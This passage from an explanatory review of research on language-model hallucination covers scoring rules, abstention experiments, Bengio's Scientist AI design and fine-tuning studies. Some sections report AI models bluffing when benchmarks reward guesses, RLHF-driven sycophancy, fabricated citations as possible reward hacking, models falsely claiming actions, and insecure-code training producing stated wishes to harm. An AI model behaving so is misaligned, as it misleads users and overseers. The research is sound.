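The unavoidable errors concern people the model has never seen, since it can memorise a date it has seen only once. The facts that appear once only help estimate how common those errors are. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a method that memorises every date in the training data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. This method is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate in the example would be at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve.

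Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their once-seen rate is near zero. The bound on errors is therefore also near zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

Other errors need a different explanation. Models often invent references, even though books and articles usually appear in several places, such as a journal, a reference list and the author's web page. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue of titles. Models can also miscount letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out while reasoning, correctly answered 1, so the error came from how V3 handled the question.

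### Why clean data doesn't solve it, and how a later stage can

Removing every falsehood from the training text would not remove these errors, since the proof already assumes error-free text. Adding examples of "I don't know" would only reduce them, because a calibrated model learns how often people abstain on a kind of question, and people abstain based on what they themselves know. If half of the training examples about obscure people's birthdays are abstentions and half are correct dates, then when asked about someone who does not appear in the training text, the model will abstain about half the time and invent a date the other half. The error rate reaches zero only if the text never answers such questions.

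A model can avoid these errors if it stops matching its training text. The simplest example is a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. If that phrase makes up 5% of the training text and the model gives it a probability of 100%, the calibration gap is 95%. The classifier rejects every other valid text, so its misclassification rate is 47.5%. Twice the misclassification rate minus the calibration gap is zero, so the bound allows a model with no errors.

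OpenAI's preprint describes a system that avoids hallucinating by answering only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and abstaining on everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk on the paper that post-training could in principle reduce them to zero.

Such a model gives up the calibration of its text distribution. Its confidence in its answers can still be perfectly calibrated, and must be fairly well calibrated for the model to abstain on the right questions. GPT-4 lost some of both kinds of calibration. Its probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning.

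### What tests reward

Even if later training can remove these errors, it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. When only right answers earn points, a wrong guess scores the same as no answer, so a model that abstains when unsure will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

To see how common this scoring is, they examined ten benchmarks behind four well-known leaderboards in June 2025:

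| Grading method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| Automatic checks of instructions or code | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Marks out of ten from another language model | WildBench | Some |

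Even WildBench may favour a guess. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which can reward bluffing.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that stated 0% confidence on every question would get a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible score if they were all right.

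The survey is a small sample, and one of its leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Scores that penalize errors have since become easier to find, including AA-Omniscience and the similar net score that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests are enough, because a developer who improves on one may lose points on many other benchmarks. They want the main benchmarks to be scored differently.

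### When an answer is worth giving

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
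|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2.) A test can give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the threshold is again 75%.

Some exams for people have used such penalties. Until 2016, the American SAT took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, so the threshold was 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A blind guess among five options broke even on average, but a student who could rule out one option did better by guessing than by leaving the question blank. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes tests of language models with a much larger penalty of 100 points, for which the threshold is about 99%.

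In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the prompt, much as students are usually told how an exam treats wrong answers. They call this an "open rubric". If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that abstains often does best when the penalty is high, and one that guesses more does best when it is low, so no single model is best at every level unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every level by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold set by that penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioural calibration". Researchers can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several penalties, without asking the model to state a probability.

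### The experiment with stated scoring

In February 2026 they tested the idea on SimpleQA, using four models of the time. They compared each model's normal answers with a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Kalai and colleagues report these average scores:

| Model | Hidden scoring, no penalty | Hidden scoring, penalty 1 | Stated scoring, no penalty | Stated scoring, penalty 1 |
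|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

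With hidden scoring and no penalty, the score is plain accuracy. The check lowered it for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed many errors. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can calculate the error rates from the first two columns. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from about 28% to 9%.

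When the prompt stated the scoring, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty for errors. The differences are statistically significant, though some are only a point or two. This reversal is partly due to a change in the check. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, there was no reason to abstain, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain in accuracy therefore came from choosing between answers, whereas the loss under hidden scoring came from abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the check also raised scores when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, because the penalty alone was enough to favour abstaining in doubtful cases.

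Stating the penalty changed the models' ordinary behaviour. Grok 4's score without the check rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold went up. But they still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

A smaller comparison shows how much a scoring rule the models aren't told can distort a ranking. In a new run of the two small OpenAI models, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini, at 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt told both to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, had looked less accurate only because it abstained more.

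### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Models responded less well to penalties in other tests. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and compared each model's decisions with its confidence. On two hard benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, scores fell well below zero as the penalty grew, because the models kept answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that abstention in that study hardly changed with the penalty, and that scores improved when the researchers afterwards withheld answers for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. The models' confidence was therefore useful, but they used it poorly when deciding whether to answer.

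How a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the size of the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one study in which an explicit instruction about saying "I don't know" made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. In another study, which used multiple-choice questions, leading models refused more as the penalty rose, but not by the right amount. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. A model that abstains more under a stated penalty may therefore be reacting to the mention of abstention rather than the size of the penalty, and only testing it at several penalties can show which.

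Another difficulty is that people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or an acronym rarely say how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and agree that tests with hidden scoring are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that such tests could base each question's penalty on the harm an error would do, which would measure whether a model can judge the stakes. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than an invented meaning for an acronym. But they admit that comparing harms is hard. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without numbers. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the guidance doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

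A scoring rule also can't tell a model how likely its answer is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own rule, which has the same kind of threshold. Under that rule, answering is worthwhile only above a certain chance of being right, but the model may not be able to estimate its chance accurately.

### Objections to the theorem

The proofs simplify by assuming that the training text has no errors, that each fact has one wording, and that the facts in the once-seen bound are independent of one another. They also assume that prompts come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reply that several of these assumptions make the model's task easier. Real training text contains mistakes, facts have many wordings, and users ask unfamiliar kinds of questions,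 all of which should lead to more errors. They also cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination.

That reply doesn't address the assumption that facts are independent of one another. Many real facts can be partly predicted from others. A person's country of birth often predicts their first language, for example, and a model that learns such patterns can answer questions about people who weren't in its training data. The bound is most convincing for details like birthdays, and it doesn't estimate how many of a chatbot's errors involve such details. Hedged answers, such as "probably in the 1970s", also don't fit its three categories.

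*Paper close reading*, a 2026 forum post about the preprint's abstract and introduction, questions whether the link between writing and classifying is informative, since anyone can turn a probability distribution into a classifier by choosing a cutoff. The link is simple, but it leads to a definite prediction about which facts a base model will get wrong, and it shows that clean data alone won't prevent those errors.

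The post's more important objection is that graders make mistakes. People and reward models can't check everything, so they may reward a false answer that looks right, even if the model had the information to give a true one. The proposal about abstention doesn't address this case, because a penalty for wrong answers has no effect on an answer the grader marks as right.

### From scoring tests to training models

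Changing how a benchmark scores answers doesn't by itself change any model's weights. Kalai and colleagues assume an indirect effect, in which developers use benchmark scores to choose data, designs and training methods, and so select for whatever earns a high score. Their experiment shows which scoring rules would favour adopting a consistency check, but not that developers would adopt it or that a model trained under the new rules would guess less. Reinforcement learning with penalties for wrong answers in the reward is a more direct test of whether such penalties reduce guessing.

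*Paper close reading* also asks why hallucination rates at leading companies fell while their scores on the usual benchmarks kept rising. OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its earlier models, especially when reasoning. In the post's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both said they didn't know Kalai's birthday, while DeepSeek's chatbot invented dates until the prompt allowed it to say it didn't know. So accuracy-based benchmarks don't prevent a company from reducing hallucinations. The *Nature* article acknowledges the decline and makes the weaker claim that such benchmarks discourage methods that trade some accuracy for fewer errors. The late-2026 differences between companies fit that claim but can't confirm it, since their models differ in many other ways.

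To show that rewards cause guessing, researchers would have to separate what a model can do from what its training encouraged. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them in an experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them for invented references by asking open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Across fifteen models, asking for citations also increased fabrication by 41.5 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

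One would expect this if post-training rewarded answers that look well supported. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which citations were real. It scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But the rise in fabrication was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to invent a source. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, so they may produce references simply because the prompt asks for them. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

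## The view that pretraining itself must aim at truth

Some researchers argue that developers should make truth the training target from the start, because a model that learns first to imitate writers and then to please readers is never trained to aim at truth. Two other groups keep next-token prediction as the first stage and look for a remedy afterwards. One trusts what pretraining has already taught the model, and the other blames the way developers score answers.

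The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

### What imitation and approval reward

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes two problems with training on human text. First, people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that predicts their text also learns how they pursue those aims. Second, many of their statements are false, so a model that treats statements as facts learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true. If someone flooded the internet with pages stating that the Earth is flat, a model trained on those pages would repeat the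 claim unless later training corrected it, and each extra page would make the correction harder.

RLHF, the usual correction after pretraining, rewards an answer for its effect on the people who judge it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please leads to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. What people write and what they approve of are both true much of the time, which helps explain why chatbots are often right. But where people are wrong, both are unreliable, so RLHF can't be relied on to correct the errors a model learned in pretraining.

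Training after pretraining also has to correct all the errors the model learned by imitating text. Developers can check only a small share of possible answers, so they depend on the model to generalise from those to the rest. Pretraining that aimed at truth would leave fewer errors to correct.

### From "X" to "source S asserted X"

The central part of the Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also produces probabilities, but for the next words of a text.

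Before training, a program rewrites the data in a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. It enters direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements as facts. It enters nearly everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but the dataset would accurately record that the Society made it in 2025. Published scientific theories also count as communication acts, so the Predictor can compare rival theories with the measurements without treating the current consensus as fact.

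The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable, which is not observed directly but helps explain the data. If many unconnected writers say that a compound is poisonous, the simplest explanation may be that it is. During training, a second component called the Explainer generates hidden statements that could account for a record. If a source has asserted X, these must include "X is true". The Predictor assigns that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement fits the rest of the data. Other explanations compete with it, such as that the writers were joking or copied one another.

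The target for these probabilities is a Bayesian posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing all the data. It starts from a prior $P_0$ over possible causal models of the world, with more weight on models that have short descriptions. It then takes account of the $n$ records in the dataset $D_n$:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $y$ is the statement and $x$ is any context that comes with it. The training loss must be zero if the Predictor's answers equal $P_n$ on every query, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor that approximates this target "honest", meaning that its answers are calibrated and not strategic. Such a Predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too few.

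This target would avoid the conflict that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary pretraining, where a model with a calibrated text distribution must invent some birthdays. For a person missing from its data, the Predictor could give each possible birthday a probability of about 1 in 365 instead of writing a date. Those answers would be calibrated and assert nothing false.

### A myth in nine documents out of ten

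Training a model to imitate text differs from training it to be truthful. Suppose nine of ten documents about a popular myth repeat it, and the tenth reports a measurement that contradicts it. A model that imitates these documents perfectly gives the myth a probability of 90%.

Now suppose the nine documents all copied one source, which is right about such matters 60% of the time, while measurements of this kind are right 95% of the time. Before seeing any documents, the Predictor considers the myth as likely to be true as false. If the myth is true, the source asserts it with probability 0.6 and the measurement contradicts it with probability 0.05. If the myth is false, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.95. The copies add no evidence, because the copyists would have repeated whatever the source said. Bayes' rule gives

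$$\Pr(\text{myth} \mid \text{documents}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.015}{0.205} \approx 0.07$$

The answer depends heavily on what the Predictor has worked out about where the documents came from:

| How the Predictor interprets the documents | Probability of the myth |
|---|---|
| Nine copies of one source, and a measurement | 7% |
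| Nine copies of one source, and one other source that is right 60% of the time | 50% |
| Nine independent sources, and a measurement | 67% |
| Ten independent sources, each right 60% of the time | 96% |

In the last row, the Predictor is more confident in the myth than the imitator because it counts nine copies as nine separate pieces of evidence. Bayesian reasoning alone therefore doesn't protect against myths. The Predictor also has to infer which sources are reliable and which ones copy from others, because the labels give only names, places and dates.

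Ordinary pretraining may already encourage a model to distinguish truth from falsehood. In the toy world that Ravfogel and colleagues built, next-token prediction rewarded a network for inferring whether a text was truthful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models group writers with similar features into "personas" and use these to tell true statements from false ones. So an imitator might contain something close to the 7% estimate, though it is still trained to output 90%. The disagreement with those who rely on post-training is then about whether a later stage can reliably bring out such an estimate, or whether the model must be trained to output it from the start.

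### No reward for the effects of an answer

A system scored on its forecasts could raise its score by changing the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. This requirement, which they call consequence-invariance, rules out rewards for pleasing a user and even choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how their forecasts turned out after release. Developers can add those outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

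The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers. It treats a released answer as an intervention and estimates what would follow if the output were, for example, 0.55. These estimates produce no training signal. A separate layer of software uses them to compare the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from staying silent, and withholds the answer if releasing it would add too much risk. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose answers cause serious harm through many coordinated errors. It doesn't cover ordinary factual mistakes.

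For truthfulness, the main benefit is that the Predictor gains nothing by telling people what they want to hear. But developers might get this benefit without changing pretraining. If they score a model's stated confidence against a fixed set of checked answers, the reward doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to its answers. This kind of post-training seems compatible with the informal version of the requirement, though RLHF isn't.

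### Objections and replies

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data would be communication acts. The Predictor might fail to learn what "X is true" means there, and treat it as "a well-informed person would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to consider "X is true" wherever anyone asserts X, so the Predictor encounters such statements in every area. They also expect the Predictor to learn the intended meaning because it fits the data most compactly. A wrong meaning would conflict with paraphrases, translations, contradictory claims and measurements. They present this as an assumption that researchers need to test, for instance by comparing the Predictor's answers on whether a claim is true and whether people assert it.

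Agreement between sources can't establish on its own whether a claim is true. Without measurements, we should expect the same documents if the claim is true and sources are right 60% of the time as if it is false and they are right 40% of the time. Only measurements or the prior can distinguish these cases. Measurements can do this for the boiling point of a liquid, but hardly for a politician's private motives. Bengio and colleagues accept that intentions are unobservable and that the Predictor can only estimate probabilities for them.

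Another objection is that a network may encode beliefs that never appear in its answers. Researchers call extracting them "eliciting latent knowledge". Ordinary models have this problem, since the probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained picked out correct answers that the models never wrote. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer must state its reasons in words, the Predictor gives each one a probability, and the final answer is calculated from these probabilities. If a plausible explanation doesn't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't cover what the system can't express in language.

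Exact Bayesian inference over so many statements is also far beyond any computer. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold in the limit of more data and computing power, and that until then the system can use wide safety margins and abstain when its approximation is poor. This requires measuring how poor the approximation is, which they leave to future work.

They do prove that the share of queries with confident errors falls to zero as training continues. A confident error here means that the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the ideal posterior is below 90%, or the mirror-image case near zero. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all queries, and the result follows almost immediately from that. It is still unknown whether a real network would get close enough with a realistic amount of computing. Because the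 definition compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with the world, the theorem also doesn't rule out confident mistakes that the posterior shares.

The most immediate gap is in the relabelling, since Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to achieve but don't provide a finished method. When in doubt, the program should label a record as a communication act, which is the safer mistake because it remains true that the source made the claim. Labelling a false claim as a fact is more serious, because the claim then enters the data as something observed. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest checking data quality and abstaining more often.

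Ordinary documents would be hard to label. A single paragraph of a news article might report a measurement, quote a minister and add the journalist's interpretation. Even in the myth example, someone has to decide whether the tenth document is a measurement or only a claim that somebody made one. Treating it as just another source raises the probability of the myth from 7% to 50%.

Rating statements instead of writing text need not make the Predictor less capable, according to Bengio and colleagues. They argue that relabelling adds information to the text without removing any, so the Predictor could in principle recover ordinary next-token predictions if asked how likely each possible next token is after a given opening. They haven't tested whether current training methods would preserve this ability, or what trade-offs that would involve.

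### No trained system so far

As of late 2026, no one has published a report of a trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe no experiments with one, and Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing the components at increasing scale. LawZero's research page lists papers on the design alongside experiments on existing language models, including one on whether the models can detect disturbances to their own activations.

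LawZero's first product will probably not test whether pretraining for truth works. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that the organisation had about 40 staff in July and was working first on a guardrail for other companies' models. Catherine Saine, a vice-president at LawZero, said that a completely new model would come "maybe at the end". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A guardrail could block harmful actions well without showing that a model trained for truth from the start gives fewer false answers.

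It would be more informative to fine-tune a pretrained model on relabelled data with the new objective, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. Their own design starts from a network with random weights, partly because such a network has no coherent goals, whereas a pretrained language model may have picked up human ones. If the fine-tuned model became as truthful as a Predictor trained from scratch, this would suggest the objective matters more than when training for truth begins. If it kept repeating popular errors, that would be evidence for starting earlier.

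### The argument from personas

A separate argument for acting early leaves next-token prediction in place. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training a model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way. As a formula:

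$$\Pr(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto \Pr(y \mid x, \text{character}) \times \Pr(\text{character})$$

The last factor comes from pretraining. If it is zero for a truthful character, no number of truthful examples can raise it, and post-training would select whichever other character best fits the examples, perhaps one who merely sounds careful. Post-training can therefore select a truthful character only if the model already learned one in pretraining.

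The evidence comes partly from training that had unexpectedly broad effects. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it no longer suggested bad intentions. In another experiment, a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The simplest explanation is that the training made the Assistant more like someone from the nineteenth century, which changed its answers to unrelated questions.

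Some false statements can also be explained as traces of the human characters a model learned to imitate. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own laptop. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. This fits Bengio's concern that a model trained to imitate writers picks up more than their knowledge.

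These results suggest that post-training often works by shifting the model between characters, but they don't show that the pretrained model lacks a truthful one. Pretraining data include a lot of writing by careful scientists and reference editors. If a model has learned to simulate them, the persona argument favours selecting a truthful character in post-training.

Human writing may lack a character who is truthful about the limits of a language model's knowledge. A careful doctor answers questions that doctors can answer and expresses doubt where doctors are unsure. A model that imitates this doctor might confidently describe a drug it has learned very little about, because it would be copying the caution of someone with different knowledge. The same problem limits adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text.

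Marks and colleagues recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data, and experiments such as Synthetic Persona Pretraining have begun to explore this approach. A model can also learn a character's behavior from descriptions alone. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Developers could describe a truthful assistant in the same way. But the Pangolin training took place after pretraining, so the result doesn't show that such descriptions must be introduced during pretraining.

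The claim that the character must already exist also assumes that post-training only selects a character, while Marks and colleagues say that it refines the character too. Refinement could combine existing parts in new ways. Post-training seems to have done this in the small Gemma model that Ferrando and colleagues studied, by linking name recognition to refusing. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. It is also unclear whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, a question that a LessWrong commenter on *The persona selection model* calls especially important. If models don't stay persona-like, the characters learned in pretraining will do less to limit what later training can produce.

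## Does fine-tuning on verified answers teach truth or guessing?

The most direct way to make a model more truthful after pretraining is to fine-tune it on questions whose answers people have checked. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a talk that this can teach a model to make things up even when every training answer is correct. The effect depends on whether the model already has the facts in those answers.

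The Decoder's report on the talk gives two examples. In the first, a model is trained to answer "science fiction" when asked for the genre of Star Wars. A model that read about Star Wars during pretraining already has this fact, so it learns to answer from what it has stored. In the second, the model is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pretraining text never mentioned *Solo*, the model has no stored answer, but training still pushes it to reply with a title. It may then learn to answer other questions with a plausible title whether or not it has one stored.

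Researchers call this kind of training behaviour cloning, because the model copies what a person does without having what the person knows. Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already described the problem. Let $h$ stand for information that the person has and the model lacks. The model's best imitation of the person's answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

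When a model imitates verified answers but lacks the information behind them, it in effect picks a plausible version of that information at random and answers as confidently as if it knew. If every training answer about a birthday is a definite date, the best imitation for someone whose birthday the model doesn't know is also a definite date, with no sign of doubt.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model could memorise the new answer, which would do no harm. But developers want fine-tuning to generalise, and for facts the model lacks, generalising means inventing answers. The same problem arises when a small model trains on a larger one's answers, since the two have stored different facts. One reader objected that training which adjusts the whole network might just teach it the new fact, as pretraining does. Another noted that supervised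 fine-tuning had reduced hallucination compared with the base model in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, and asked for evidence that it could increase it.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

A year later, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test on a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked it every question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer, built from the most probable token at each step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

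| Group | The model's answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
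| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, varying the share of unknown facts. They tested it on separate facts, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy was usually best after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set hardly changed accuracy. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every training answer, and its test accuracy had fallen. The fall was larger when more of the training facts were unknown.

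A straight line describes the relationship well. If $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts, then test accuracy in per cent is roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

If a model already knows half the facts in its training set, it scores about 40.6% after learning only that half and 36.4% after learning the unknown half too. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question absent from the training set, so learning where an obscure place is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

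Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned to answer without any basis, as Schulman feared. But training can also cause more wrong answers by damaging facts the model had stored, and some of their own results suggest this happened. When every training fact was unknown to the model, long training cut accuracy on highly known test facts from 95.6% to 55.8%. A habit of guessing wouldn't by itself explain why the model lost answers it had reliably given before.

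Fine-tuning on maybe-known facts, which the model retrieves unreliably, gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Most of the gain was on other maybe-known facts, so training on such facts seems to help the model retrieve similar ones.

### Overconfidence and forgetting in a small model

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each attribute value was. After a long plateau, they began to link attributes to individuals and, at the same time, became overconfident about people they had never seen.

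This overconfidence appeared before any fine-tuning, so copying human answers can't be its only cause. It also limits the argument that pretraining produces calibrated models. The training text covered the same people repeatedly, so the loss never penalised overconfidence about anyone else. The models were still less confident about people outside the training text than about people in it, and later training could build on that difference.

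The researchers then fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover later but didn't prevent the initial loss. The attention layers, which move information between words, changed little. A much simpler network without attention showed the same forgetting, so the likely cause is damage to the feed-forward layers, where models of this kind store many associations between names and facts.

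### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to prevent this forgetting. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiments, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two, as the model got used to the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts.

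One remedy is to freeze part of the network so that training can't change it. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. This suits developers who want to teach a style of answering and don't need the model to learn the facts in their examples.

The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy as a "teacher". They then trained on all the facts with an extra penalty for moving away from the teacher's output probabilities. Leaving out a setting that smooths the probabilities, the loss is

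$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the training answers. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
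| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | None in the training set | 95.8% |

Methods that limit changes in the weights rather than in the outputs preserved at most about 83% of the old facts at a similar rate of learning.

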